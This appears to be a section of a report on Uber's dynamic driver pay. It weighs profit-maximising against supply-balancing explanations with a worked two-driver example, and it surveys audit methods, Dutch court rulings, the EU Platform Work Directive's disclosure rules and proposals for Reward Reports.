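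No court has yet ruled on whether dynamic pay is lawful or whether it has lowered drivers' incomes. But in April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that several decisions by Uber and its rival Ola, including assigning rides and calculating prices, met the legal test for automated decision-making. It ordered Uber to explain how it uses drivers' data and profiling to set dynamic pay, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*.

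In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically without properly informing them. Uber said it would appeal. The fine concerns a different use of automation, so it is not evidence about pay.

### A faulty target or a profitable one

The foundation alleges on its website that Uber trained its software to assign work and set pay "in a way that maximises profits". If that is true, lower pay would be one of the ways the software achieves its objective, not an accident of a badly chosen proxy, and it would be wrong to call the system misspecified. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the system would be directly aligned with Uber's goals but not socially aligned.

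The legal scholar Veena Dubal calls the underlying practice algorithmic wage discrimination. It means paying individual workers different hourly rates for broadly similar work, using formulas that draw on detailed data about location, behaviour, supply and demand. Dubal objects to unpredictable pay as well as low pay. When the formula keeps changing and workers cannot see it, they cannot predict what they will earn in an hour, and Dubal compares such work to gambling against the house.

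Uber argues that flexible prices match the supply of drivers with passengers' demand, and this argument has a sound economic basis. A fixed rate pays too little for an awkward trip to a remote suburb, so drivers refuse it and the passenger gets no ride. If Uber pays more for that trip and less for an easy one, it can serve more people with the same money. Castillo and colleagues' work on Manhattan also shows how much passengers and drivers can lose when prices don't respond to a shortage of cars.

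These accounts are hard to tell apart from pay records alone. Suppose a passenger pays £20 for a trip, and the software can offer a driver either £10 or £14. From past behaviour, it predicts how likely each of two drivers is to accept:

| | Chance of accepting £10 | Chance of accepting £14 | Uber's expected gain at £10 | Uber's expected gain at £14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 90% | 95% | £9.00 | £5.70 |
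| Driver B | 30% | 90% | £3.00 | £5.40 |

The expected gain is what remains of the fare after paying the driver, multiplied by the chance of acceptance. Software that maximises it would offer £10 to A and £14 to B for the same work, because A is less choosy.

Now suppose Uber set the software to fill as many trips as possible while offering no more than £12 on average. With one such trip for each driver, offering £10 to A and £14 to B would fill 1.8 trips on average (0.9 + 0.9), compared with 1.25 if the offers were swapped. The software would make the same offers as before, even though its objective doesn't include profit.

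Unequal offers can therefore confirm Dubal's description of how drivers are paid without showing what the pay system optimises. Even a company that wanted only to serve more passengers could end up paying the least to the drivers most willing to accept low pay.

Other evidence would separate the explanations better:

- **Offers to similar drivers.** If two drivers are equally close to the same passenger, a system that responds only to local supply and demand should offer them the same amount. A lower offer to the driver who usually accepts low pay would show that the software personalises pay.
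- **Pay during shortages.** If a shortage of drivers raises fares, drivers' pay should rise too, since higher pay is what attracts more of them. If Uber keeps the increase, the higher fare is not helping to bring in drivers.
- **The total that Uber keeps.** If savings on easy trips pay for difficult ones, Uber's share of all the money should stay about the same. A lasting rise, after allowing for inflation and other costs, would favour the profit explanation.
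- **Internal tests.** Uber could have compared the old and new systems, as DiDi did with its matching software in Brazil. If managers saw that drivers' hourly pay fell and expanded the system anyway, the fall was at least an accepted cost.

The Oxford data provide only weak evidence of what the system optimises. The 38% rise in what Uber kept per hour supports the profit explanation, but Uber's losses on some trips are consistent with subsidising difficult rides. Drivers whose pay held up had accepted a larger share of their offers, which seems to contradict the idea that the software pays willing drivers less. But they may have accepted more because they received better offers.

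The system's target could also be wrong for Uber itself. Software that maximises the gain on each trip would not account for drivers who quit months later because of low pay. If Uber then had to spend more on recruitment, the software would be hurting the company as well as the drivers. Uber could check whether drivers who received lower offers were more likely to leave, and it would have a commercial reason to correct the target.

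### Ways to study a system from outside

An early way to study Uber was to imitate its customers. In *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* (2015), Le Chen, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson ran 43 simulated copies of the passenger app in San Francisco and Manhattan for four weeks. They recorded prices, estimated waits and the positions of nearby cars, and worked out how often surge prices changed and the boundaries between pricing areas. Rosaia later used the same approach in New York to measure idle time.

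Researchers can audit an app across a whole district without the company's help, sending identical requests at the same moment to see whether prices differ. But passengers' apps do not show what drivers earn. To test personalised pay this way, researchers would need many drivers to record the offers on their screens, including those they refused.

Data requests reveal more of the company's records. Binns and colleagues used them to get data on payments, waiting times and, for some periods, passengers' fares. The files had no common trip number, so the researchers had to match payments to trips by their times. A change in Uber's system also removed the true passenger fare from the files for a year, just before the event the researchers wanted to study.

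Data requests also depend on the company's cooperation. Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* reports that Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber in France from 2015 to 2019, suspected that drivers who rejected too many rides received fewer offers. He says Uber refused his requests or met them only in part. He then worked with PersonalData.IO, a Geneva association that helps platform workers obtain their data and has been trying to reconstruct how Uber's system works. Uber also argued in court that collective requests abused data protection rights, but the judges disagreed, according to App Drivers & Couriers Union's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*.

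Even complete records of past trips would not show what the software would have done if a driver or a fare had been different. Policy changes can help researchers work this out, as they did in Hall and colleagues' study of Uber's fares. Dynamic pay reached London before the rest of the UK, so researchers could in principle compare drivers there with drivers in places that did not yet have it. But Uber has not published the dates for each region, and most drivers in the Oxford sample work in London.

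Such a comparison would show how dynamic pay affects earnings and waiting, but not what the system optimises. To learn that, outsiders need the company's code, its instructions to engineers or the results of its experiments. A court can order the company to hand these over. In the Deliveroo case, the company's failure to explain its rankings counted against it.

Court orders can be slow to take effect. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in 2023 that Uber could not use trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain its decisions. That October, a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). These payments came from a dispute over two dismissed drivers.

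The methods work best together. Drivers' records could show that pay fell most for people who had accepted low offers. A staggered introduction could show whether the software caused the fall, and internal documents could show whether Uber wanted or expected it.

### What platforms would have to disclose

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, would give workers some of this information without a lawsuit. It covers people who work through digital platforms, about 43 million in the EU according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The directive's best-known rule presumes that workers are employees if the platform directs and controls them, unless the platform can prove otherwise.

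The directive also requires platforms to tell workers which decisions their automated systems make or support. Platforms must describe the main parameters, their relative importance, and how a worker's personal data or behaviour affects the result. Workers gain the right to contest significant decisions and have a person review them (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). At least every two years, platforms must evaluate, with workers' representatives, how these decisions affect working conditions.

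This could settle whether Uber personalises pay. If a driver's past acceptances lower later offers, Uber would have to disclose them as one of the main parameters. But a list of parameters may not reveal what the software optimises. In the example with two drivers, both versions of the software use the same information about who is likely to accept, but one maximises profit and the other maximises completed trips.

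EU countries had to adopt national laws to put the directive into effect by 2 December 2026. Only four of the 27 met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which is listed with the other three by Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About half of the remaining countries were debating a law at the start of December. The directive will not apply in the UK, which has left the EU, so British drivers will still have to rely on data requests and the courts.

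*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Thomas Krendl Gilbert and other AI researchers, proposes that developers publish a document stating what a system optimises, why they chose that target and how they measure the system's performance. The document would also record who the system affects, what could go wrong and who oversees it. Developers would update the document whenever they changed the system or learned more about its effects, because a system that keeps learning can behave differently long after its launch.

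For dynamic pay, such a report might give the software's target as maximising Uber's expected gain per trip, subject to a limit on unfilled requests. It would show whether the software takes drivers' waiting time into account, and record any later change to the target along with its measured effect on hourly pay. Drivers could then see whether Uber had failed to measure longer waits or had measured and accepted them.

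The reports are voluntary, and a company that profits from low pay has little reason to publish an honest one. It could describe its aim as "marketplace balance" without giving the formula. A regulator could reduce these problems by making the reports compulsory and giving auditors access to the code and to the company's experiments. The auditors could run the software on past requests and vary one detail at a time, such as a driver's record of accepting low offers, to see whether the pay changes.
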